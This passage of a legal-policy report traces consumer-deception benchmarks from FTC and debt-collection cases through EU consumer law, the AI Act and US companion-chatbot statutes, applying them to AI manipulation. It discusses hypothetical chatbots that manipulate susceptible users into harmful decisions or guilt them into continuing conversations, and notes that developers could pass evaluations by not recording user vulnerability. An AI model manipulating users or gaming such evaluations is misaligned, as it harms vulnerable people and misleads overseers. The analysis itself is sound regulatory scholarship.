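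Preston and Richards replied that the study measured something else. It asked whether viewers had understood the message, while the law asks whether they ended up with a false belief about the product. If an advertisement falsely says that a blue car is green, a viewer who understands it perfectly is deceived. Jacoby's team had assumed that all its advertisements were truthful, so its results say little about false ones. (Preston had often served the FTC as a consultant and expert witness, but the objection does not depend on who makes it.)

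The industry was partly right, because some people will misunderstand any message and it is unfair to blame the sender for all of their errors. But the average error across 60 unrelated clips is the wrong amount to subtract. A better baseline would be the error rate in a second group shown a corrected version of the same advertisement. The control condition in an AI study provides this kind of baseline. The percentages in the table can't serve directly as limits on a chatbot's average effect because most of them count everyone who held the false belief, including people who would have held it anyway.

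Surveys were also rare. Preston and Richards cite a study of 3,337 FTC cases from 1916 to 1973. In 87% of them, the only tangible evidence in the record was the advertisements themselves. In those cases, the commissioners read the advertisement and decided how consumers would take it, so the reference population was mainly one they imagined, whatever the law called it.

### The ordinary member of a targeted group

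The second feature that softens the 1983 test, the targeted-group rule, also goes back to *Kirchner*. Directly after the passage about pastry, in the same paragraph, the commissioners wrote that if a seller aims advertising at a specially susceptible group, such as children, the FTC must judge it by its effect on that group.

The policy statement names children, the elderly and the terminally ill only as examples. Whether a group gets its own test person depends on the facts of the case. The statement says that terminally ill people might be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. One of its precedents is *Travel King* (1975), in which the FTC charged that sellers had exploited the hopes of seriously ill people and their families by offering trips abroad for an "operation" that did not exist. In another, from 1964, the agency said that children are too young and inexperienced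 to realise that a toy advertisement may exaggerate.

The rule can also raise the benchmark. The FTC would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so it might allow a claim that would mislead patients.

The rule has two limits. First, it protects the ordinary members of a group, not the most easily led. A claim that fools only the most desperate 2% of terminally ill patients could be allowed, as could one that fools 2% of the public. Second, the seller's audience has to be identifiable. The statement's summary refers to a practice that "affects or is directed primarily to" a group, and its longer discussion refers to practices "targeted to" one. A company's mailings to cancer patients meet both descriptions, but a general-purpose chatbot that adapts its arguments to a grieving user doesn't clearly meet either, because its developer aimed it at everyone.

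### Where the lower benchmark survived

Debt-collection law continued to protect credulous consumers after the FTC abandoned that standard. Congress passed the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act in 1977 to stop collectors from harassing and misleading debtors. In *Jeter v. Credit Bureau* (1985), a debtor sued over a letter that threatened to recommend legal action against her. The trial court asked how a reasonable consumer would understand the letter, but the Eleventh Circuit, an appeals court, held that the correct test was how the "least sophisticated consumer" would understand it. When Congress passed the act, courts still read the general law on deception as protecting the ignorant and credulous. Congress had thought existing law inadequate, so it would have been strange for the new act to protect people less.

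In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), the Second Circuit described the least sophisticated consumer as someone who knows a little about the world and reads a collection notice with some care. Courts did not take the phrase literally to mean the one person in the country who understands least, whom almost any letter would mislead. The case began with a demand for $9.42 over a magazine subscription. The letters carried the printed signature of a lawyer who had not reviewed the debtor's file, and the court found them deceptive because they implied that he had. But it also said that the test must protect collectors from bizarre or idiosyncratic readings.

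In *Gammon v. GC Services* (1994), a debt collector's letter had boasted that government agencies used its systems to collect taxes, which could suggest that the government backed the demand. The Seventh Circuit let the debtor's claim proceed, but replaced the term "least sophisticated consumer" with "unsophisticated consumer". It reasoned that the least sophisticated consumer would literally be the one at the very bottom of the scale, and that courts had not been applying a standard that low. In *Pettit v. Retrieval Masters* (2000), the same court held that a statement is misleading only if it would mislead a significant fraction of the population, which brought the lower benchmark close to the FTC's "significant minority" standard.

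Canada's best-known case began in 1999, when Jean-Marc Richard of Quebec received a sweepstakes letter from the publisher of *Time* magazine. Large capitals announced that he had won US$833,337, but smaller type made this conditional on his holding the winning entry, which he did not. Richard's first language was French, but an English-speaking executive at his company also thought the letter meant he had won. Richard took out a subscription and sued when the cheque never came.

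Quebec's Court of Appeal ruled against Richard because it thought a consumer of average intelligence and scepticism would not have been misled by Time's letter. In *Richard v. Time* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. It held that the average consumer under Quebec's Consumer Protection Act is "credulous and inexperienced" and relies on an advertisement's general impression. This consumer trusts merchants and does not look for qualifications in small print, but can still understand the plain meaning of words if the layout does not obscure them. Richard received $1,000 in compensation and $15,000 in punitive damages.

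The Canadian court kept the word "average" but changed its meaning. The same letter might have misled the American reasonable consumer, who may read only the headline. The average consumer in EU law is more observant.

The *Richard* test has since lost some influence outside Quebec's statute. An Ontario court applied it in 2013 in a case under the federal Competition Act, and took as its standard a credulous and technically inexperienced buyer of mobile-phone services. But in 2024 the federal Competition Tribunal used ordinary consumers of the service as its standard when it ruled against the cinema chain Cineplex over an online booking fee. The American tests have changed less, and the FTC still uses the definition of deception in its 1983 statement.

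### What the revisions teach about thresholds

Choosing between the credulous and the reasonable consumer changed fewer outcomes than the arguments over the choice suggest. Cliffdale lost under both American tests, and courts assumed that even the least sophisticated consumer reads debt collection letters with some care. Courts that started from the credulous consumer still excluded outlandish readings, and the FTC still protected consumers when only a minority was misled, even after it adopted the reasonable consumer. The remaining disagreement was largely about how many people a claim had to mislead. An AI developer that promises to protect "average" or "vulnerable" users has likewise settled little until it states how many of them would have to be misled.

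The choice of group can still decide a case, as the invented chatbot in the first section shows. It led 1.67% of all its users into a harmful decision, close to the 1.4% that the FTC dismissed in Firestone. The figure was 40% among the most susceptible 1% of users, about the same as in the Ford case, and 14.4% for the two riskier groups together, roughly the same as in Benrus Watch. These comparisons are loose, because the chatbot's figures count extra harmful decisions and the surveys counted beliefs. The chatbot would probably pass a significant-minority test applied to everyone. It could fail under the targeted-group rule, but only if someone could show that the riskier users form a recognisable group.

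A single percentage also can't suit every kind of harm. Pertschuk and Bailey would have accepted a smaller share where people risked injury or large losses, and the Ninth Circuit in *Kirchner* required no percentage where people could drown. Suppose a regulator tolerates a claim that misleads up to 20% of buyers into wasting $10, an average loss of up to $2 for each person exposed. If the mistake costs $1,000 instead, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 0.2% to keep the average loss the same. No tribunal acted on a share near that small in any of the surveys in the table, yet a chatbot that discusses people's savings could easily cause $1,000 losses.

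## How does European consumer law combine average and vulnerable consumers?

Under a 2005 directive, European Union law normally judges a seller's conduct by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. It uses the average member of a narrower group instead when the seller targets that group, or when a practice is likely to affect only a recognisable group of vulnerable people and the seller could have foreseen this. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, and in November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would widen the definition of vulnerability.

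### A test person made for a common market

The concept of the average consumer came from disputes about trade rather than fraud. If one country banned a package because careless shoppers might misread it, producers elsewhere in Europe could not sell it there. In *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) trace the concept to the 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* ruling, in which the Court of Justice showed that it preferred informing consumers to banning what might confuse them.

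A 1995 case about ice-cream bars followed the same reasoning. During a promotion, Mars printed "+10%" on its wrappers, on a coloured band that covered more than a tenth of the wrapper. A German trade association wanted to stop Mars from using the wrappers because shoppers might think the bar had grown in proportion to the band. The Court answered that reasonably circumspect consumers know that the size of a marking need not match the size of the increase.

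The Court of Justice settled on its present formula for the average consumer in *Gut Springenheide* (1998). A German company sold "six-grain" eggs, although the six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed. The German court asked whether to find out what actual buyers expected or apply an objective standard. The Court of Justice told it to consider the presumed expectations of an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Judges could normally do this without a survey, though they could commission one in a difficult case.

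The European Court asked judges to imagine an average consumer rather than count a share of the public, and the preamble to the 2005 directive states that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". American tribunals, by contrast, were comparing survey results and deciding whether 4% or 14% of the public was enough.

The standard's link with trade limits what an AI evaluator can borrow from it. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* (Emiliou, 2024) quotes the Commission's guidance on why the law leaves out the "very credulous, naive or cursory consumer". According to the guidance, protecting this consumer would be disproportionate and create an unjustified barrier to trade. A developer creates no such barrier when it includes the most gullible users in a test of its own chatbot. It may have other reasons to leave them out, such as the cost of testing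 or the loss of useful features, but it has to argue for those separately.

### One letter and three test persons

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers what businesses do to sell to consumers in the EU. Its general rule, in Article 5, prohibits a practice if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, consumers' economic behaviour. Professional diligence is roughly the care and honesty that people can expect from a trader.

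For the second condition, the test person is usually the average consumer whom the practice reaches. If the trader directs the practice at a particular group, it is the average member of that group. Article 5(3) covers practices likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this effect, the test person is the average member of that group, even if the trader was not aiming at the group.

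Suppose a company tells people by letter that the telephone network is changing and that they need an €80 adapter to stay connected. The letter doesn't mention that their phone provider would give them one free. Suppose also that the letter falls short of professional diligence.

| Who receives the letter | Who buys because of it | Test person | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every household | A few anxious people of all ages | The average consumer | Allowed |
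| Only people with an emergency alarm on their landline | Most of them | The average alarm user | Prohibited |
| Every household | Most people over 80, and hardly anyone else | The average person over 80 | Prohibited, if the company could have foreseen it |
| Every household | The most anxious 5% of people over 80 | The average person over 80 | Allowed |

The third row matters most for a general-purpose chatbot, which the American targeted-group rule does not clearly cover. The European directive could cover it, because the directive does not require the trader to have targeted the vulnerable group. Over time, the company in the table may also find it harder to claim it did not know who was buying, since its own order records will show this.

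Article 5(3) covers credulous consumers only if they belong to a clearly identifiable group and the trader could reasonably foresee their vulnerability. These conditions make it compatible with the average consumer test, which deliberately leaves very credulous people out. Trusting people scattered among the public aren't a clearly identifiable group, but customers who have answered several of a company's earlier prize letters probably are, and the company can foresee how they will respond to the next one.

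The last row of the table raises the question of how many members of a group a practice must affect before it counts as affecting the average member. Emiliou points out that the directive's preamble treats the average consumer as the "typical consumer", which sounds closer to a median than to a mean. The invented chatbot in the first section led 40% of the most susceptible users into a harmful decision, so it did not change the decision of a typical member even of that group. A European judge could therefore find no breach, although American tribunals have acted on much smaller shares. But the test is not statistical, so the judge could instead decide that a practice that harms 40% of a vulnerable group is likely to distort the behaviour of its average member.

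### What counts as distortion

To count as material distortion under the directive, a practice must "appreciably impair" the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and thereby cause a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only whether the decision changed, so they do not show whether the model impaired people's judgement or gave them a better argument.

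For some practices, the directive does not use a test person. An annex lists conduct that is unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush the buyer. The authority has to prove only that the trader did it. The annex misses new practices until a revision of the directive adds them, just as a count of a model's manipulative techniques misses new techniques.

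### A loan, an insurance policy and the rational consumer

Between 2015 and 2018, the Italian lender Compass Banca offered insurance to people seeking personal loans. The insurance covered events unrelated to the loan, such as illness, and customers could get the loan without it, but they signed both contracts at the same time. According to Hinrichs and De Hert, Italy's competition authority argued that consumers widely saw the loan and the insurance as inseparable. This is an example of framing, in which how a choice is presented changes what people choose.

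The authority wanted a seven-day gap between the signatures. Compass Banca refused, but it agreed to let customers cancel the insurance and recover unused premiums. It also proposed to contact them after a week to confirm that they still wanted the policy, and to pay that week's premium itself. The authority found this insufficient and fined the company €4.7 million in 2019 for an aggressive practice. A right to cancel helps customers who realise they made a mistake and act on it, while a compulsory pause also helps those who would never have looked at the contract again.

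Compass Banca lost in a regional court and appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which referred five questions to the Court of Justice. The first was whether the average consumer is *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory, or whether judges should also consider bounded rationality. Bounded rationality is the theory that people often decide without all the relevant information and respond to how a trader presents information.

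Emiliou was the Advocate General in the case, an adviser who proposes an answer to the Court before it rules. He concluded that the average consumer is not always rational. He reasoned that "reasonably" observant does not mean "perfectly" observant, and that a directive against distorting people's decisions would serve little purpose if people always decided rationally. He thought judges should look at the situation. For example, even the average consumer may be unable to make an informed decision about a product that people tend to buy compulsively or under emotional stress.

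Compass Banca argued that because Article 5(3) of the directive protects vulnerable groups separately, the average consumer must be someone who can act rationally in any circumstances. Emiliou replied that extra protection for some people does not imply that everyone else is invulnerable. AI developers could make the same mistake if they added a separate test for vulnerable users and then treated the results for everyone else as a formality.

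### What the Court decided

The judgment of 14 November 2024 reached much the same conclusion without the economists' vocabulary. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a post by specialists on the blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law, explains the reasoning. The Court said that being reasonably well informed means knowing what any consumer can be presumed to know, not the details of a particular transaction. A trader can therefore distort the average consumer's behaviour by withholding those details. The Court also said that a consumer can be reasonably observant and circumspect and still have cognitive biases.

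The Court supported this with its earlier decisions. People pay more attention to some kinds of goods than to others. Sellers can mislead consumers by emphasising one part of a price, even if the rest appears elsewhere in the advertisement. In technical fields, the average consumer may be unable to follow the details of an offer without clear information.

But it must be "duly established" that, in the specific situation, the practice affects a reasonably observant person enough to materially distort their behaviour. The mere risk of a bias is not enough, so a regulator can't prove the practice unfair just by showing that the lender used framing, a well-known bias.

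The Court found that offering the two contracts together was not on the list of banned practices. It also found that the offer was not aggressive in itself, because framing does not necessarily involve pressure. The practice could still be misleading if it led customers to believe that they could not have the loan without the insurance, a question the Court left to the Italian judges. The Court also allowed national authorities to impose a cooling-off period once they have found a practice unfair, provided that no equally effective remedy would restrict the trader less.

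An experiment could help the authority establish distortion. The lender could offer half its applicants both contracts at once and the other half the insurance a week later. If many more people in the first group bought the policy, the timing would have changed their decisions. The authority would still have to show that signing both contracts at once had impaired their judgement, since some of them may just have found it convenient. The law does not require such an experiment, because the directive also prohibits practices that are merely likely to distort behaviour.

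### How much did the ruling change?

Commentators disagree about whether *Compass Banca* changed the average-consumer standard. According to the blog *Recent developments in European Consumer Law*, some readers think the Court said nothing new, because EU law had never adopted *homo economicus* as its model, while others may celebrate a victory for behavioural economics. In the blog's own view, courts that want to rely on biases will face a high bar. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, approves of some parts of the judgment and criticises others, but thinks it allows a change in how courts construct the average consumer.

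Hinrichs and De Hert call *Compass Banca* a "cautious update". The Court had already been realistic about consumers in particular fields. In *Teekanne* (2015), a fruit tea's box showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, though the tea contained neither, and the Court held that a correct list of ingredients might not be enough to prevent shoppers from being misled. *Teekanne* concerned food labels, whereas *Compass Banca* accepts cognitive biases in the law on unfair practices generally. Hinrichs and De Hert expect national courts to diverge because the Court gave them little guidance on when distortion is duly established.

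The best reading of the case seems to be that a regulator can now make a new kind of argument but still has the same burden of proof.

The judgment also leaves the lower boundary of the average consumer unclear. Luzak (2025), in *European "consumer" notion*, finds it reassuring that a practice escapes prohibition if it would mislead only, in the Court's words, a "very credulous or naïve consumer". Hinrichs and De Hert summarise the position more strictly, saying that a practice isn't unfair if it distorts the behaviour only of consumers less circumspect than the average. If 100 people were ranked by credulity, the first version might exclude the five most credulous from protection, while the second could exclude about half.

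Surveys and other data on how people behave can help judges decide where that boundary should be, but cannot settle the question. As *Recent developments in European Consumer Law* points out, the directive leaves national judges to decide how much protection consumers ought to have.

The Court's list of circumstances may be the most useful part of the ruling for AI evaluators. When it considered whether the offer was misleading, the Court mentioned that loan applicants are normally in need, that the contracts were complex, that the two offers came together and that customers had little time. It thus treated the average consumer of a personal loan as someone who needs money. Crowd-workers dividing an imaginary sum between two funds are not under the same pressure. An evaluator could follow the Court's example by recruiting ordinary people in a difficult situation, such as people who are actually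 looking for a loan, without first deciding whether they are a vulnerable group.

### From personal traits to circumstances

The directive's list of vulnerabilities covers infirmity, age and credulity, but not grief, debt or loneliness. A healthy, sceptical man of 50 who has just lost his wife has none of the listed characteristics. The preamble introduces the same characteristics with "such as", and in its 2021 guidance the Commission interprets the list as open to vulnerabilities that depend on context, but Article 5(3) itself contains no wording that leaves the list open.

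The UK has already changed its wording. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains that British law implemented the directive through regulations made in 2008, and that Parliament later decided to replace them with equivalent provisions in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The act, which replaced the regulations in April 2025, lists age, physical or mental health, credulity and "the circumstances they are in" among the things that can make consumers vulnerable. It still uses the average member of the vulnerable group as the test person, and still requires that the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the vulnerability.

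The EU may now follow with the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. The act would repeal the 2005 directive and turn its rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Despite its name, it covers shops as well as websites. According to the explanation accompanying the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal keeps the substance of the directive's general rule and adds new obligations for digital markets.

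The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must still agree on a text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act enters into force. Until then, courts will keep using the 2005 tests.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares the existing Article 5(3) with the proposed text, which replaces infirmity with disability, keeps age and credulity, and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The drafters took this phrase from the directive's rules on aggressive practices, where it applies to traders who knowingly exploit someone's misfortune. In Article 5(3), it would help determine whose reaction counts.

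Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. They think it clarifies how the directive had come to be interpreted rather than adding a new principle. A trader who argued today that the directive's list of vulnerabilities is complete would lose.

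The new wording would cover the bereaved man if his grief was serious enough to impair his judgement. It might not cover someone who is merely tired or lonely. If the rest of Article 5(3) is unchanged, a court would still have to identify a group, such as recently bereaved people, and consider its average member. Groups defined by circumstances are harder to identify than groups defined by age, because people enter and leave them and no register lists them. A company may still be able to recognise its customers' circumstances. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, a law firm's commentary, notes that modern technology lets traders detect grief or financial stress. Users also often tell chatbots about both.

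Another clarification could matter for chatbots that provide companionship. The directive protects "transactional decisions", which sounds like purchases. Sibony and colleagues report that the proposal would expressly include a decision to continue using a service. If a companion chatbot made users feel guilty whenever they tried to end a conversation, regulators could judge it by whether people stayed, even if nobody spent anything. Influence over votes or political opinions would remain outside these rules, which cover only commercial practices. (The EU's AI Act has its own rules on manipulation.)

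### Personalised prices and "reasonable certainty"

The proposal protects vulnerable people less firmly when a company personalises its prices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 13 would prohibit prices based on profiling (the automated analysis of personal data) if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The trader would not have to process more personal data to find out.

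Article 5(3) makes a trader responsible for effects on a group that it could reasonably be expected to foresee, even if it did not foresee them, whereas Article 13 requires the trader to know something about the individual customer. Suppose an algorithm learns to charge more to people who shop late at night and never compare prices. Many of them may be ill or in distress, and the company could have worked this out. But Article 13 would probably not apply, because the company has not labelled anyone as vulnerable. A regulator could still try the general rule, but it would have to prove material distortion, which is not needed under Article 13 because a breach of that article is automatically unfair.

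The condition has a reasonable purpose, since a duty to identify vulnerable customers would require companies to collect data about customers' health, debts and family lives. But it also gives companies a reason not to find out who is vulnerable. A similar condition in an AI evaluation would count harm to vulnerable users only if the developer already knew who they were, so a developer could pass by keeping no records.

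The limits on personalised advertising would be even narrower. Article 12 would ban advertisements based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health records. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment also included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 omits this ban.

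### Manipulative interfaces and shopping agents

Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit traders from designing or running online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". This phrase refers to consumers in general, not to the average consumer, so courts may have to decide whether the consumer benchmarks in Article 5 apply to it.

For specific techniques, the proposal relies on a longer list of banned practices. In *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a report in the Czech trade press, Dolejš counts 62 items on the list, including ten deceptive interface designs, such as presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The Commission could add further designs without a full revision of the law, so new techniques could be banned sooner after they appear. Sibony and colleagues would go further and let the Commission update the whole list, including the part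 that covers offline practices.

The proposal's main rules on AI concern agents that buy on a consumer's behalf. Dolejš reports that Articles 26 and 27 cover software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effect without human intervention. On first use, consumers would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds (such as those above a maximum price), or none, and they could change this setting at any time. Where approval is required, the agent would have to show the price and the seller's identity before the consumer gives it.

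These rules would give people control over an agent but would not test whether it manipulates them. A consumer who trusts the agent too much could choose to confirm nothing and so lose a chance to notice a bad purchase. If the agent buys alone, the seller's message may reach only the software, and none of the directive's test persons describes how software reacts. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal can provide a high level of consumer protection when AI agents are involved.

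## Whom do rules written for AI protect from manipulation?

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating anyone, and separately bans those that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models focuses more on whole populations and powerful decision-makers. American laws on companion chatbots mainly protect children and people who mention suicide or self-harm. Twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026, but only New York's, California's and Hawaii's were in force in December.

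### Two prohibitions in the AI Act

Both bans are in Article 5 and have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulative techniques, has four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets them all:

1. Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so cause a decision they would not otherwise have made.
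4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5's wording on distortion comes from EU consumer law, but the article also applies outside commerce, for example to a chatbot that pushes someone towards violence. Unlike consumer law, it requires significant harm.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how regulators should apply these conditions. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission thinks a system can break the rule even if no human intended it to manipulate, because it may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data. Incidental manipulation does not count if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

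Article 5(1)(b) applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", whether or not they use a manipulative technique. The system must also distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. But a regulator need not show that it appreciably impaired anyone's ability to decide, because the Commission reasons that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

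Breaking either rule can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These are the act's highest fines, so the Commission wants regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

### Average people and particular individuals

Under the Commission's guidelines, the test for a system that affects a group is whether its technique is likely to appreciably impair the decision-making of an "average" individual in the targeted group. The Commission based this test on the "average consumer" standard in EU consumer law, which it wants the AI Act to complement.

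But if the average individual's perspective proves difficult or ineffective to assess, the guidelines also allow regulators to examine a case from the perspective of specific individuals. The Commission gives the examples of very tailored or personalised manipulation and harmful effects on specific vulnerable groups. Regulators then consider how far the system can undermine those individuals' autonomy, and whether they have suffered significant harm or are likely to.

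The average individual remains the starting point, and the exception is optional. But the exception could apply to many chatbot cases, because chatbots tailor their replies to each user.

One of the guidelines' examples doesn't mention an average user. In it, a provider's chatbot, meant to promote healthy living, exploits some users' vulnerabilities and leads them into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water. If "certain users" can reasonably be expected to follow its advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, the chatbot breaks Article 5(1)(a) unless the provider has taken appropriate precautions. The Commission does not specify how many users must be at risk.

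A judge applying the consumer directive might clear the hypothetical chatbot from the first section because it did not affect the typical member of even its most susceptible group. Under the guidelines, a regulator could base a case on a few of the people harmed, if the chatbot had used manipulative techniques and the harm was significant. The regulator could not observe what those people would have done without the chatbot, but the guidelines require only a plausible causal link.

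A provider can't escape responsibility by not finding out which users are vulnerable, because the test in the guidelines is what it could reasonably have foreseen. The guidelines excuse a provider that could not foresee a user becoming depressed because of life events outside their conversations with the chatbot that the provider did not know about. That excuse would be weaker if the user had told the chatbot about a bereavement.

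### How vulnerability affects the assessment of harm

According to the guidelines, vulnerability makes people easier to influence and makes the same harm worse for them. A harm that is less significant for people in general may be significant for children, older people or people with disabilities. For the groups in Article 5(1)(b), including socially or economically disadvantaged people, the Commission recommends a precautionary approach when the risk is uncertain.

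Regulators should also consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and whether small harms accumulate. Without significant harm, even plainly manipulative techniques fall outside Article 5. For example, under the guidelines, Article 5 does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

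The Commission illustrates each kind of vulnerability in Article 5(1)(b) with practices that the ban could cover and others that it would not.

| Vulnerability | Could break the rule | Would not by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects | A system that helps children learn |
| Disability | A therapy chatbot that exploits users' limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products | An app that people with disabilities can't use |
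| Social or economic situation | Advertisements for predatory financial products aimed at people in dire financial straits | Targeting people by their phone model or how much they travel |

A social or economic situation is usually lasting, such as extreme poverty or membership of an ethnic minority, but temporary unemployment or excessive debt can also count. The guidelines exclude "grievances or loneliness" because anyone may experience them. The same reasoning would seem to exclude grief, though it is not listed. The proposed Digital Fairness Act, by contrast, would recognise serious misfortune as a source of vulnerability.

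A company that exploits a lonely or grieving person could still break Article 5(1)(a), but the regulator would have to prove a manipulative technique and an appreciable impairment of the person's judgement. The widower who talks to a chatbot every night therefore has weaker protection than a man of the same age in heavy debt, even if the chatbot influences both equally. (If he is old enough, his age might bring him back under Article 5(1)(b), provided that the system exploits a weakness that comes with age.)

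Article 5(1)(b) can apply to a chatbot offered to everyone. One example in the guidelines is a chatbot whose users happen to include migrants. It detects their discontent and pushes them towards violent extremism.

### Large populations and decision-makers in the Code of Practice

The AI Act also imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can comply by following a voluntary code of practice (statement by the code's chairs, *AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists four specified systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. It defines this as the use of persuasion, deception or personalised messages to strategically distort what people believe or do, by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers".

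These two populations call for different tests, so a developer that tested only crowd-workers would have examined at most half the definition.

The definition mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, but vulnerable people aren't one of the two populations. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that harmed 10,000 isolated users in separate conversations would be "targeting" a large population. A developer could consider such harm under another heading, because the Code includes risks to public mental health among its examples to draw on when looking for further systemic risks.

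The Code's general standards for evaluations only indirectly affect whom developers should test. An evaluation needs external validity, which means its results should be a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers may show this by documenting how the test differs from real use. They may show that the results are accurate within the test through large enough samples and adequate statistical power. These definitions don't name any group to recruit, so a developer could arguably satisfy them by testing crowd-workers and documenting how they differ from its users, without recruiting a more representative sample.

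### Reasonable people, known minors and users in crisis

California passed its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that respond like a human and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says this definition likely includes some general-purpose chatbots.

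LegiScan's text of *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) sets a different condition for each of its main protections. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. The operator must refer users of any age to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

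Under this law, an adult who believes that an obviously artificial chatbot is human has no right to a disclosure. A teenager gets one automatically, but only if the operator knows the teenager's age. The crisis rule is the most tailored to the individual of the three because it depends on what one person has said, but it does not protect people who hide their distress. None of these rules stops a chatbot from using guilt to keep a lonely adult talking.

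### Adam's Law

California's second statute, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, makes ignorance of a user's age a much weaker defence. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties begin on 1 July. Operators will have to determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will mostly receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system. For web users, the state's proposed regulations permit methods such as facial analysis and treat a user's own statement of age as insufficient.

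The full text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) lists 14 kinds of conduct that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent when a user is a child. These include discouraging breaks, excessive flattery, claiming to be conscious, and asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them. An evaluator could count how often these appear in conversations with a user who seems to be a child, without measuring whether any child gives in.

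Operators that let children use their chatbots must also assess the risk of harm before they release a new or substantially modified one. The assessment covers any reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm to a child, but it covers psychological harm only if the harm is severe and reasonably foreseeable in "a reasonable child". It therefore leaves out unusual emotional reactions but includes unusual physical dangers, much as the FTC in *Kirchner* protected the minority of swimmers who might drown.

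A child is anyone under 18, and the act does not specify how old the reasonable child is. An operator could therefore assess the risk to a typical 16-year-old and overlook the risk to a 9-year-old.

The act does specify whom to test in one case. By 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test their interfaces with representative samples of child users and parents. But these tests measure whether families can find and use the safety features, not whether the chatbot manipulates children.

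The two statutes also seem to leave a gap in protection for minors, because Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start six months later. The crisis rule and the reasonable-person disclosure will still apply during the gap. If an operator checks ages and admits only adults, these two rules are also the main protections that vulnerable adults have under the statutes.

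### What triggers protection in other states

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by September, before Adam's Law. All 12 require providers to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer those users to help. Several also cover other crises, such as eating disorders. The laws differ more on when minors receive extra protection.

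| Law | In force in December 2026? | When minors get extra protection |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Yes | The operator knows the user is a minor |
| California, Adam's Law | No | Always, unless the operator has determined that the user is an adult |
| New York's companion law | Yes | It has no extra protection for minors |
| Rhode Island | No | It has no extra protection for minors |
| Colorado | No | The provider must make reasonable efforts to estimate age |
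| Georgia | No | As in Colorado, but only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content |
| Connecticut | No | Providers may not offer minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions |
| Most of the others | Only Hawaii's | The provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor |

"Reason to know" is broader than knowledge. A provider might have reason to know that a user is a minor if she keeps asking for help with her eighth-grade homework, even if her account gives her age as 30.

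Connecticut's rule depends on what the chatbot could foreseeably do to a minor, not on how minors react on average. A low average effect would therefore be a poor defence if testers could get the chatbot to behave in a prohibited way. In 2025 California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a bill with a similar test, according to a California Legislature analysis.

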